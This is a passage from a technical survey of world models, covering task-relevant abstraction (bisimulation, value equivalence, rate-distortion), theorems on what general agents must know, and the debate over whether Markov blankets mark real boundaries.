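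QCC-WM, a video world model from November 2026, uses this idea of grouping things by how they respond to actions. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained it to predict ultrasound images from four earlier frames and the planned movements of the probe. The model first predicts how each part of the image will respond to those movements. It then groups parts with similar responses into macro-variables, six for straight-line movements and six for rotations, and keeps the grouping fixed while it predicts the next four frames. It uses the predicted motion of the macro-variables to help shift the last real image into place. Finally, it measures its generated frame with the same grouping and corrects the regions that differ from its prediction.

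Over four frames, or about 0.13 seconds, QCC-WM's perceptual error (a measure of how different two images look) was 49 per cent lower than that of the best of seven competing models. Over sixteen frames it was 30 per cent lower, but the pixel error was less than 1 per cent lower than the nearest competitor's, and three competitors preserved image structure better. On a second set of recordings, of people's forearms, QCC-WM did best on all five measures at every length, though the test recordings came from only three people.

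The macro-variables account for little of the 49 per cent reduction in error. Fu and colleagues also tested a baseline that used the probe's movements directly, without macro-variables. Its perceptual error was 0.079, compared with 0.142 for the best competitor and 0.073 for the full system. The baseline's error was therefore already 44 per cent lower than the best competitor's, and adding the macro-variables and the corrections that depend on them reduced it by a further 7.5 per cent.

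Better images do not show that the macro-variables are causal either. Fu and colleagues state that the consistency they impose on predictions does not imply strict consistency under interventions, and that a model given actions as inputs will not necessarily identify the true causal variables. A direct test would take pairs of scans with the same macro-variable values but different details, and check whether the same probe movement changes those values in the same way.

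## The view that the task fixes the level of detail

Causal feature learning finds the right variables once someone has chosen an effect, but it doesn't specify which effect to choose. On the task view, the agent's goal determines this. A chess-playing robot has to know where the pieces stand, but it doesn't need to know the grain of the wooden board, even if the grain is easy to predict. Its memory and experience are limited, so any capacity it uses to model the grain is unavailable for the game. A bounded agent should therefore model only what could change its decisions. Many systems model more than that. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) notes that a network that learns by predicting whole images often wastes capacity on details irrelevant to the task.

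### Rewards, policies and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. A reward is a number the agent receives at each step and tries to accumulate. The value of a state under a policy (a rule for picking actions) is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90 per cent as much, and one two steps later for 81 per cent. A value function gives the value of every state.

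One common way to calculate values is to start with any guess v and correct it repeatedly. Each correction, called a Bellman update, replaces the guess for a state s with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the state that follows:

$$T_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

Here A is the action that policy π picks and S′ is the next state. Repeating the update from any starting guess leads to the true values.

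Suppose the greenhouse earns a reward of 1 for every hour that the heater is on. Nobody acts on the greenhouse, so the only policy is to wait, but the values could still guide a decision, such as which of two greenhouses to take over. In the two-state heater model, a running heater stays on with probability 0.8 and an idle one comes on with probability 0.6. From a first guess of zero, one update gives 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and the next gives 1.72 and 0.54. The numbers stop changing when

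$$V_{on} = 1 + 0.9\,(0.8V_{on} + 0.2V_{off}), \qquad V_{off} = 0.9\,(0.6V_{on} + 0.4V_{off})$$

The solution is about 7.80 for "on" and 6.59 for "off". The full three-state model gives 7.80 for both a and b and 6.59 for c. The heater model is therefore exact for this task, although it omits the worker's health.

### Bisimulation

The heater model gives the correct values because it satisfies a condition called bisimulation, which Givan, Dean and Greig adapted to decision problems in 2003. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and have the same total probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. This is the lumpability condition, except that it must hold for each action and the rewards must also match.

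*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) describes how to find the groups. The method starts with all the states in one group, splits it wherever rewards differ, and keeps splitting any group whose members have different chances of moving to some group. In the greenhouse, the heater reward separates c from a and b. The heater description is lumpable, so the splitting stops there. The reward supplies the starting partition that Shalizi and Moore left to the observer.

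If there is also a penalty of 1 for every hour in which the worker is unwell, the reward is 1 in state a and 0 in both b and c. The first split then produces the alarm description, which is not lumpable, so the next split restores all three states. The true values are 3.59 for a, 2.02 for b and 2.37 for c. A heater model that gives "on" its long-run average reward of one third assigns a value of 2.60 to "on" and 2.20 to "off". Someone using this model to choose a greenhouse would always take one with the heater on, even when the worker inside was unwell and a greenhouse with the heater off was worth more.

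Exact bisimulation is too strict for most practical purposes. A penalty of only 0.01 would also separate a from b, although their values would differ by just 0.016. Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a distance between states. With their suggested weights, it is

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big[(1-\gamma)\,|r_s^a - r_{s'}^a| + \gamma\, W_d(P_s^a, P_{s'}^a)\Big]$$

W is the smallest total, over all ways of turning one set of next-state probabilities into the other, of each amount of probability moved times the distance between the states it moves between. States at distance zero are bisimilar. For the small penalty, turning a's probabilities into b's means moving 0.4 from a to b, so d = 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.4 × d, or about 0.0016. Dividing a distance by 1 − γ gives an upper limit on the difference in value, here 0.016. A modeller can therefore merge states that are close together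 and know how far apart their values could be.

### Value equivalence

Bisimulation determines which states a model may merge, while *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares whole models. Given a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a number to each state, a model is value equivalent to the environment if both give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets.

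Adding policies or functions shrinks the set of acceptable models. A three-state model of the greenhouse has nine transition probabilities, and because each row of three must add up to 1, six are free. To give the right update for the heater values, 7.80 and 6.59, the model needs the right probability, from each state, that the heater will be on an hour later. That leaves three free. Those three determine how often a running heater will have an unwell worker beside it, so a model in which the worker never falls ill would pass. Requiring the model to also match a function that depends on the worker's health fixes the remaining three, and only the true model passes.

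For |S| states, |A| actions, m policies and k functions, the number of free probabilities is at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

provided that no policy or function is a combination of the others. (A constant function counts towards k, and every model matches it automatically.) The limit reaches zero when m = |A| and k = |S|. Policies and functions multiply in the formula, so each new function removes more freedom when there are more policies to match.

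The same work shows that fitting the observed transitions as closely as possible can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available. In the greenhouse, health predicts its own next value better than the heater reading predicts its own, so a learner with room for one two-valued variable might well keep health. With the heater reward, its model would give states a and c the same value, about 7.11, when the true values are 7.80 and 6.59.

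The original definition demands too much in the limit, where a model has to match every possible function, including many that are not the value function of any policy. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the model give each policy the same value function as the environment does. Many models can meet this requirement even for all policies, and the best policy in any of them is also best in the environment. If values depend on only one part of the state, the model can give the other part any dynamics. Grimm and colleagues have in mind things like the background of an image, but the heater reward doesn't depend on the worker's health, so the model can give that any dynamics too.

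One can go further and consider only deterministic policies, which always pick the same action in the same state. Leaving out any of these is unsafe, because the omitted policy might be the best.

### Choosing a model within a tolerated loss

Even a value-equivalent model may be too much for an agent to learn. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, imagine an environment with many independent parts, in which the nth part can pay at most 1/n per step. The hundredth part can add no more than 0.01, yet a standard algorithm will try to learn that part as fully as the first. They apply rate-distortion theory, the study of how far one can compress data for a given loss of quality. (The information bottleneck is a relative of this method.)

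Their measure of loss, d, is the largest squared difference between the Bellman updates of the true environment M and those of the simplified model M̃. The agent doesn't know M and has only beliefs about it. For a tolerated expected loss D, the cheapest model is the one that needs the fewest bits about M:

$$R(D) = \min_{\tilde M}\; I(M;\tilde M) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[d(M,\tilde M)\big] \le D$$

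At D = 0 this is exact value equivalence. At the start of each episode of H steps, the agent draws a plausible environment from its beliefs and compresses it as far as D allows. It follows the best policy for the compressed environment, then updates its beliefs based on what happened.

Regret is the reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. Over K episodes, its expected value is at most

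$$\sqrt{\Gamma K R(D)} + 2KH\sqrt{D}$$

The first term covers the reward lost while the agent learns. It is smaller for a simpler model, and it shrinks per episode as the agent gains experience. The second term covers the reward lost by simplifying the model, and it stays the same in every episode. With ten steps per episode, rewards between 0 and 1, and D = 0.0001, the second term is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. If the agent can hold only R bits, the same bound applies with R in the first term and the smallest loss achievable with R bits in the second.

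These guarantees depend on Γ, an upper limit on the squared regret per unit of information gained. Arumugam and Van Roy assume that a single limit holds for all episodes and leave the proof to later work. They also leave open how to run the algorithm in high-dimensional settings, so for now the result is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for building agents. Under this trade-off, the model might leave out the worker if the penalty for illness is 0.01 but include the worker if it is 1, so whoever sets the penalty also decides what the model contains.

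### When the task changes

The main objection to this view is that a model fitted to one task can be useless for the next. If the greenhouse's owner introduces the penalty for illness after an agent has learned the heater model, the model has no variable to which the penalty could apply. The agent has to learn about the worker before it can recalculate its values.

A milder version of the problem arises within a single task. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games at a very high level, learns a model that predicts rewards, values and promising moves but never the next board or image. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, its training procedure reduces an upper limit on the error in proper value equivalence. Jinke He and colleagues then trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and compared the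 rewards the models predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences earned. The models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and their accuracy fell as a policy differed more from those that had collected the training data.

MuZero still works because its search favours moves that its policy network already rates highly, and the model is more accurate for those moves. The model is therefore least reliable for finding a very different way to play, which is where it would be most useful.

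### What agents with many goals have to know

Defenders of the task view can reply that an agent with enough different goals cannot have such gaps. The theorem by Richens and colleagues makes this precise. It assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully, with fixed transition probabilities, at least two actions and a route from every state to every other. The agent must choose deterministically, and its goals are sequences of instructions to reach certain states or take certain actions, either immediately, at the next step or eventually.

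The either-or choices in the proof work like bets. Suppose some action makes the worker ill three times in ten. The agent must use its first move to choose whether to aim for at most k illnesses or more than k, and then try the action ten times. For k = 2, a perfect agent chooses "more than two", which has a 62 per cent chance. For k = 3, it chooses "at most three", which has a 65 per cent chance. We can infer from this switch that the probability of illness is near 0.3, and longer series of trials give a more precise estimate.

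Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents broke the theorem's main assumption because they failed completely at some goals of every length tested. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals with more steps (n). Even a complete table of transition probabilities generally doesn't show which of two variables influences the other if both change in the same step. An agent can pursue new goals without knowing this, but it may need to know it if the environment changes.

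The theorem is a weaker reply to the objection than it first appears, because its goals can refer to every state on the list, and generality forces detail only about the things that the goals mention. An agent that succeeds at every goal about the heater must know how the heater behaves, but this doesn't imply that it knows anything about the worker. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that the theorem holds even if all states look identical to the agent, so long as the goals refer to the underlying states. The agent can move at random, since it has no deadline, and needs to know only which bet is better. But if the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

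No imperfect agent is equally reliable at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an agent whose policy is not optimal and depends only on the current state and the goal will exceed any given failure rate below 100 per cent on some sufficiently long goal. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix the maximum length of a goal in advance. The result suggests testing agents one transition at a time. Success at a web task, for example, may depend on a single step such as logging in, and an agent can succeed even if its model of things it never relies on is completely wrong.

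Lu and colleagues give a test for individual transitions with an error of at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

where δ, the failure rate on goals about that transition, is below one half. For a flawless agent and goals of about 50 steps, the limit is about 0.01, compared with 0.1 under the earlier theorem for an event of probability one half. The drawback is that their procedure takes the true probability P as an input. It can check whether an agent knows something that the tester already knows, but it can't uncover anything new.

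### What task-trained models keep and discard

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested whether agents that succeed at a task have accurate models of it. They studied three systems: DreamerV3, which learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards; TD-MPC2, which predicts rewards and values without reconstructing observations; and LeWM, which learns without rewards and plans afterwards. The tasks were to control a pendulum, a pole on a moving cart and a simple robot arm. Each model predicted its own internal state several steps ahead from a known series of actions. The researchers then compared this prediction with the internal state the model formed from what actually happened, scoring a perfect match as 100 per cent.

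On the cart task, when TD-MPC2 received the exact physical state, its predictions thirty steps ahead, less than a second of simulated time, scored 83 per cent, and it earned a reward of 878. A version that received one camera image plus the true velocities scored only 5 per cent but still earned 865. For one model trained on 30 tasks, reward on a task had no detectable relation to prediction accuracy on that task.

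To find out how agents succeed with such poor predictions, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that predict rewards, values and actions, and planned with the remaining dynamics model alone. Performance held up where the dynamics were accurate. It dropped sharply for the pendulum and cart models that had learned from images, so the removed parts had been compensating for inaccurate dynamics. This result affects how to read the theorem about general agents. The theorem concerns what an outsider can recover from an agent's choices, and that knowledge may not be in the component that engineers call the world model.

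The models also generally retained positions more accurately than velocities. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained separate networks to read both from the models' internal states. For positions, the error was mostly between 0 and 7 per cent of that of networks trained on shuffled answers, while for velocities it was between 3 and 22 per cent. A single image doesn't show velocity, so a model has to infer it from several. When the researchers supplied velocities to the version of TD-MPC2 that receives three images, its ten-step score on the cart task rose from 30 to 81 per cent, but its reward hardly changed.

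The reward may not explain everything the models lost, because LeWM, which learned without one, also recorded velocity less well from images than from the physical state. It scored 97 per cent at ten steps from images but earned only 151, compared with 757 from the physical state, because swinging the pole upright takes longer than its accurate predictions last. Predicting accurately was not necessary for success, and doing so over a short period was not enough. The environments were simple and deterministic, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples rather than as a finding about all world models.

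Other researchers discard detail on purpose. *TaskSense* (2026) uses an attention mechanism to select the parts of an image that matter to the task before the world model encodes them, so the rest takes up no capacity. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) aims to keep only what helps predict task-relevant changes under the robot's actions, and defines relevance by the robot's joint positions and gripper. A person standing nearby who never affects the arm could easily count as irrelevant under this definition.

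Whether a model can recover from a change of task also depends on which data the agent stores. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) examines agents that learn several tasks in sequence while still training on recordings of the earlier ones. On a task that the agents' policies always forgot, the world model's ability to tell rewarded steps from unrewarded ones ended at 99, 106 and 101 per cent of its original level in three runs. The model's internal representation drifted, so the model kept this ability only because it continued to train on the old recordings. An agent that stores raw camera images could in principle use the same method to learn about a worker whom its first model left out, if the camera was pointing at the worker.

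## Are boundaries found in the world? The Markov blanket dispute

A task can determine what matters to an agent only after someone has decided where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. Some researchers think nobody has to decide this, because real boundaries leave a statistical trace that a good model could detect. They usually call this trace a Markov blanket.

### What a blanket is

Let Z be the variables that describe the inside of a system, S those that describe the outside, and B those in between. B is a Markov blanket if it accounts for every dependence between inside and outside:

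$$P(s,z \mid b) = P(s \mid b)\,P(z \mid b)$$

This is the mediation condition for natural latents, except that a blanket normally consists of some of the system's own variables. The conditional mutual information I(S;Z | B) measures how far a candidate blanket fails this condition. It is the number of bits that someone who already knows the blanket would learn about the inside by observing the outside, and it is zero for a perfect blanket.

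Suppose each of the three is a single Gaussian variable. The outside and the blanket have a correlation of 0.8, and the blanket and the inside have a correlation of 0.5. If the blanket is perfect, the outside and the inside must have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Suppose it is 0.5 instead. The correlation that remains after allowing for the blanket is

$$r = \frac{0.5 - 0.4}{\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.5^2)}} \approx 0.19$$

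and the leak is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-r^2)$, or about 0.03 bits.

The inside and outside of a perfect Markov blanket can still be correlated. If their correlation is 0.4, the outside gives 0.13 bits of information about the inside, all of which is also available from the blanket. An agent can therefore learn from its environment through a blanket that doesn't leak. The essay *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* disagrees, arguing that real boundaries must leak for an agent to learn, but its practical suggestion to accept any blanket that leaks less than some small amount ε is still sensible.

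The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets for Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. In such a network, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. The other causes are included because a shared effect links them to the variable. For example, if a car won't start, learning that the battery is fine makes an empty tank more likely. Statisticians can use Pearl's blankets to identify which variables a calculation can ignore, but the blankets don't represent physical boundaries such as skins or cell walls.

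### The claim that a thing is whatever has a blanket

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a physical meaning in his free-energy principle, a mathematical account of systems that maintain themselves. On this account, a thing is a set of internal states with a Markov blanket around it. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.

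Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, defends this definition by calling it a truism of physics that a thing must be separable from everything else. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, sketches an argument for it. On this argument, two interacting systems with nothing to keep their statistics apart would mix until samples from one looked just like samples from the other, leaving only one system. Any two systems that stay distinct must therefore have a blanket between them. The conclusion does not follow, because two systems can have different statistics and still share information that no blanket accounts for.

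Friston and his colleagues also hold that the inside of a thing behaves as if it were making inferences about the outside. In the Gaussian example with a perfect blanket, when the blanket has the value 1, the expected external state is 0.8 and the expected internal state is 0.5. The expected external state is 1.6 times the expected internal state whatever the blanket's value, so an observer can treat the expected internal state as an estimate of the external one. In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022) call such a rule a synchronisation map. They accept that the principle holds only "vacuously" for simple linear systems like this one. They argue that it becomes informative when the expected external state changes over time and the internal state follows it.

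AI researcher Andrew Critch wants a definition of boundaries that would be useful for AI safety. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he divides the full state of the world into an environment E, the system's interior or "viscera" V, and a boundary. The boundary has a passive part P, which the environment mainly controls, and an active part A, which the viscera mainly control. These correspond roughly to an agent's observations and actions. Critch calls the boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket" and measures the approximation with two quantities:

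$$\text{Infiltration} = \operatorname*{Agg}_t\; I\big(V_{t+1},A_{t+1};\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfiltration} = \operatorname*{Agg}_t\; I\big(P_{t+1},E_{t+1};\,V_t \mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$$

Agg is an average or maximum over time. Infiltration is how much the environment helps predict the next state of the viscera and the system's next action, given the system's present state, including its perceptions. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction, from the viscera to the environment and the passive boundary.

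Critch also requires a living system to make decisions that maintain its boundary. He models these decisions as a rule that takes the current V, A and P and returns the next V and A. Such a rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Critch avoids Friston's assumption that organisms minimize free energy. He points out that many organisms settle for results that are good enough, and he thinks they last because they tend to preserve themselves as decision-makers.

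Critch lists eight problems that a good definition of boundaries might help with, including confining an AI to approved output channels, getting it to accept correction, limiting its side effects, and respecting human preferences that change over time. He hopes that different parties could agree on what counts as crossing a boundary, because mutual information and causation, unlike preferences, do not differ from person to person. Not every crossing is a violation. For example, when two single-celled paramecia exchange DNA, each opens its boundary according to its own decision rule. Critch suspects that colonies of living systems tend to develop norms for respecting boundaries, and that there is a theorem to this effect, but he labels this speculation.

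Critch's measures depend on the time step more than he suggests. In the greenhouse example, if we treat the worker as the inside and the heater as the outside, with no boundary variables, neither variable improves a forecast of the other. Infiltration and exfiltration are therefore both zero, and the boundary counts as perfect. But the heater and the worker share 0.31 bits of information, and an unwell worker recovers in any hour in which the heater goes off. That coordination happens within the hour, so comparing one hour with the next misses it. Critch doubts that the resolution of the time steps is crucial. He may be right for a fully detailed model with very short steps, but a learned world model will rarely be that detailed.

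The measures also depend on which histories are likely, so a soap bubble in a room where nothing ever touches it may score as well as a cell that can survive being poked.

### Map or territory

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that Friston and his followers mistake a feature of the model for a feature of the world. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a scientist's description of a system, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries. Pearl blankets have a long record of success in statistics, and they object to using that record to support Friston blankets, which are a different idea.

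They present a dilemma to people who think Markov blankets are real boundaries. If a blanket is just a statistical tool, it cannot settle a question such as where a mind ends. If its users add assumptions about what makes a boundary real, they can settle the question, but the answer then comes mostly from those assumptions rather than from the mathematics.

The history of the idea supports them. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy saw a conflict between Markov blankets and the view that a mind extends into the body and its surroundings. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, used the same concept to defend the extended mind, arguing that the boundary it picks out in an organism is neither unique nor fixed. Since the concept has been used to support both sides, it probably does not establish where the mind's boundary is.

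In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) makes two replies. The first is that both kinds of blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings, just as the number 1 is the same number among the whole numbers as among the reals, although only the reals have anything between it and 2. That is true, but Bruineberg and colleagues can accept it and still ask why a blanket in a model should correspond to a surface in the world. His second reply is that the free-energy principle needs no such correspondence, because scientists can treat all models as useful fictions, including their models of boundaries. That position is coherent, but taking it means giving up the disputed claim that blankets reveal where boundaries really are.

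Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, try to soften the dilemma. A researcher might start by using a blanket only as a tool, then add the processes by which a cell produces its own membrane, and so gradually move towards claiming that the boundary is real. This seems a fair description of how scientists come to believe that something exists. But the evidence for a real boundary would then come largely from the membrane and its chemistry, which is close to what Bruineberg and colleagues argued.

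### How common are blankets?

A more technical dispute concerns whether physical systems have blankets at all. Early work on the free-energy principle assumed that a blanket arises when the inside and the outside have no direct connection. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions this assumption. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, trace the intuition behind it to networks that have no loops and do not represent time.

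A short calculation shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose that each hour the outside is 0.894 times its previous value plus noise, the blanket is 0.894 times the previous outside plus noise, and the inside is 0.699 times the previous blanket plus noise, with enough noise to keep every variance at 1. The outside never acts on the inside directly. Yet at any given moment the correlations are 0.8 between outside and blanket, 0.5 between blanket and inside, and 0.5 between outside and inside, as in the leaky example. This happens because the inside depends on the blanket's state an hour ago, and the present outside provides information about that state that the present blanket does not.

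Someone who knew the blanket's whole history would learn nothing from those clues, so the leak would vanish. Newer versions of Friston's theory therefore define blankets over histories instead of momentary states. Beck and Ramstead adopt this version in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) and agree that systems without direct connections do not generally have blankets in their long-run statistics.

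Others have tried to rescue momentary blankets. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out when a missing connection does guarantee independence. Take a system that has settled into a steady state with roughly Gaussian statistics. Let $H_{ij}$ be zero when variables i and j are independent given all the others, and let Q describe the part of the system's motion that circulates, like water in a whirlpool. If j has no direct influence on i, the two are independent given the rest exactly when

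$$\sum_{t \neq i} Q_{it}H_{tj} = 0$$

Sakthivadivel adds up such sums over all pairs of inside and outside variables to get a blanket index, and says a system has a weak blanket if the index is small. The main result is that, for a broad class of systems, the probability of having a weak blanket approaches one as the number of variables grows. The proof assumes a steady state and interactions on several timescales, so that the fast ones average out. Only the variables that the system's existence depends on need a blanket, so an organism can still eat and excrete.

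The reasoning is that a sum of many positive and negative terms mostly cancels. Suppose every entry of Q and H is −1, 0 or 1 at random. With 100 terms, the sum will typically be about 7, and the most it could be is 100. With 10,000 terms it will typically be about 67 out of a possible 10,000. The index therefore shrinks from about 7 per cent of its maximum to less than 1 per cent, and it is this relative size that goes to zero. The sum itself has grown tenfold. (If nearly all the entries are exactly zero, as Heins and Da Costa suppose, the sum itself can vanish.)

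The result helps the realists answer Raja and colleagues' objection that the free-energy principle cannot cover every interesting system because some have no blanket. Ramstead replies that essentially all large systems have one in the weak sense, and suggests that this may resolve difficult cases such as candle flames.

But it makes blankets much less useful for finding boundaries. *On Bayesian Mechanics* gives a teaspoon of water, with roughly 10²³ molecules, as an example of a system large enough for the result to hold. If the left half of the water has a weak blanket against the right half, then having a blanket doesn't indicate that something is a thing in the ordinary sense. The work accepts that the principle defines "things" by stipulation, which is legitimate, but a stipulated definition can't show where boundaries lie in the world.

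A theorem about typical systems is also weak evidence about organisms and machines either way, because they are not random samples from the space of possible systems. Exactly closed descriptions, for example, are vanishingly rare among random systems, yet physicists and engineers use them all the time.

Beck and Ramstead, who work within Friston's framework, acknowledge that a blanket merely indicates one possible way to divide a system in two, and that every snapshot of every microscopic element has one. Friston usually addresses this by requiring that a blanket always consist of the same elements. Beck and Ramstead find this requirement too loose, because any segment of an unlit fuse would count as a thing, and also too strict, because a flame, which moves through its fuel, would not.

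### Boundaries that move

Organisms raise the same difficulty as flames. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (Nave, 2022) argues that living things continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so neither an organism nor any adequate model of one has a stable blanket.

Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, gave a sharper version, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a model has one variable for each small region of space at each moment. A blanket is then a fixed set of these variables. If the greenhouse worker will walk to whichever door someone knocks at, north or south, no fixed set of regions contains the worker and nothing else in both cases. A different model could have a variable for "the worker, wherever that is", but whoever built it would have had to identify the worker first, without using a blanket.

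Wentworth answered that a blanket can be any random variable defined from the model's original variables, not just a set of those variables. For example, the temperature at the surface of the worker's skin is well defined wherever the worker goes, even though the regions that determine it change with the worker's location. Demski accepted this answer and marked his essay as no longer endorsed, because its argument had wrongly assumed that a blanket must be part of the underlying causal diagram.

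Moving blankets are mathematically possible, but the withdrawal leaves open the problem of how to find them. Wentworth thought the simplest version of the theory lacked an account of where the agent is. Demski added that a freely defined variable such as skin temperature has no arrows in the causal diagram, so it is hard to say which influences run inwards and which run outwards. Critch needs that distinction to separate perception from action.

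### Finding blankets in data

In 2025, Beck and Ramstead built an algorithm that finds boundaries from recordings of many small elements, such as the positions of particles. It labels each element as object, boundary or environment at each moment. An element's label can change as the object moves or exchanges matter with its surroundings, but it cannot change from environment to object without first changing to boundary.

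The model also has three sets of hidden summary variables, s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the object. They evolve together according to

$$\begin{pmatrix} s \\ b \\ z \end{pmatrix}_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} A_{ss} & A_{sb} & 0 \\ A_{bs} & A_{bb} & A_{bz} \\ 0 & A_{zb} & A_{zz} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} s \\ b \\ z \end{pmatrix}_{t} + \text{noise}$$

up to a constant term. The zeros prevent the object and the environment from influencing each other except through the boundary. Each element's measurements depend only on the summary that matches its current label.

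The labels, summaries and rules depend on one another, so the algorithm fits the model by estimating them in turn. It estimates how probable each label is given the current summaries, then re-estimates the summaries given those labels, and after repeating these two steps it adjusts the rules. This is a form of variational expectation maximization, a standard method for models with hidden variables. Beck and Ramstead ran 50 rounds of training at least ten times for each system and kept the run with the best score. The score is higher for models that fit the data, with a penalty for needless complexity, and they use this penalty to choose among the many possible blankets.

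They tried it on four simulated systems.

| System | Labelled as object | Labelled as boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, five hanging balls that pass on a swing | Most often, the moving balls | Balls in the brief moment of collision |
| A burning fuse | The flame | The front and back edges of the burning zone |
| The Lorenz attractor, a point that circles chaotically in two regions | The point while in the left region | The point while crossing between regions |
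| Particle Lenia, a cell-like swarm of particles | Five objects, including a nucleus and a membrane | A separate boundary allowed for each object |

The most impressive case is the fuse, where the algorithm followed flames that moved unsteadily and stopped identifying a flame as an object when it went out. By contrast, an older algorithm with fixed labels always picked out the middle ball of Newton's cradle, however the balls were moving.

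Other results give less support to the view that boundaries are found in the world. The second most common solution for Newton's cradle treated the stationary balls as the boundary, the ball swinging on one side as the object, and the ball on the other side as the environment. Both this solution and the most common one match ways that people see the toy, and nothing about the toy makes one of them correct. The Lorenz system contains only one point, so its "boundary" separates two kinds of behaviour rather than two things. In Particle Lenia, the algorithm gave the membrane a new label when it grew whip-like arms, and gave the nucleus a new label when it tightened. A person would probably count two objects that changed, but the algorithm counted several.

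The equations treat the object and the environment symmetrically, so they can't determine which side is the object. With the fuse, the environment's summary tracked the flame's position, while the object's summary tracked the heat.

The modeller must also make several choices before the algorithm starts: what to measure, how many objects to allow (eleven for Particle Lenia), how many numbers each summary may contain, and how many different patterns of measurement can share a label. The published version assumes linear rules, so it treats more complicated behaviour as noise. It also assumes that the labels change independently of the summaries, so without new data the label probabilities soon drift towards uniform. For these reasons, Beck and Ramstead warn that the algorithm is not reliable for prediction, which is a serious limitation for a world model. They judged its labels mainly by whether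 they looked sensible, and they deny that the labelled objects need have any "metaphysical significance". They consider a label good if it makes the data easier to predict and compress.

In *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, Possati (2026) lets an object's purpose help determine its boundary. A designer states what the object has to do by giving target values for properties of its surface, each with a tolerance and a weight. The modified algorithm fits the data as before but adds a penalty for every target it misses by more than the tolerance. In simulations, a gradual change in the requirements could produce a sudden change in the kind of boundary. When the data were weak, the requirements had most of the influence. In the limiting case where the data carry no information, the requirements alone determine the kind of boundary.

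## Agent, environment or both: what a world model is a model of

An agent sends actions to its environment and receives observations from it, wherever one draws the boundary between them. Baltieri and colleagues distinguish three kinds of world model, and any of them can be trained on the same record of these actions and observations.

An environment model predicts observations from actions, so a planner can use it to work out what each action would lead to. An agent model predicts actions from observations, which helps anyone who needs to anticipate what a robot or a driver will do. A joint model predicts the whole stream of actions and observations, with nothing supplied from outside. The greenhouse model resembles a joint model, since nobody acts on the greenhouse.

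### The smallest model for each question

Take two histories, h and h′, each a record of past actions and observations. The smallest environment model treats them as one state if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every possible sequence of future actions:

$$\Pr(\overrightarrow{o} \mid \overrightarrow{a}, h) = \Pr(\overrightarrow{o} \mid \overrightarrow{a}, h') \quad \text{for all } \overrightarrow{a}, \overrightarrow{o}$$

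These are causal states for a system with inputs. Together with the probabilities of moving between them, they make up the environment's epsilon-transducer. Swapping the roles of actions and observations gives the agent's epsilon-transducer. The joint stream of actions and observations has no inputs, so its smallest model is an ordinary epsilon-machine.

The joint model predicts the most, but it can be much smaller than the environment model because it covers only what this agent does. The environment model has to cover everything that any agent might try.

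### A hidden bit

Baltieri and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that contains one hidden bit. At each step the agent either resets the bit to the result of a fair coin toss or holds it unchanged. The agent then gets a reading of the bit that is wrong with a fixed probability, say 10 per cent.

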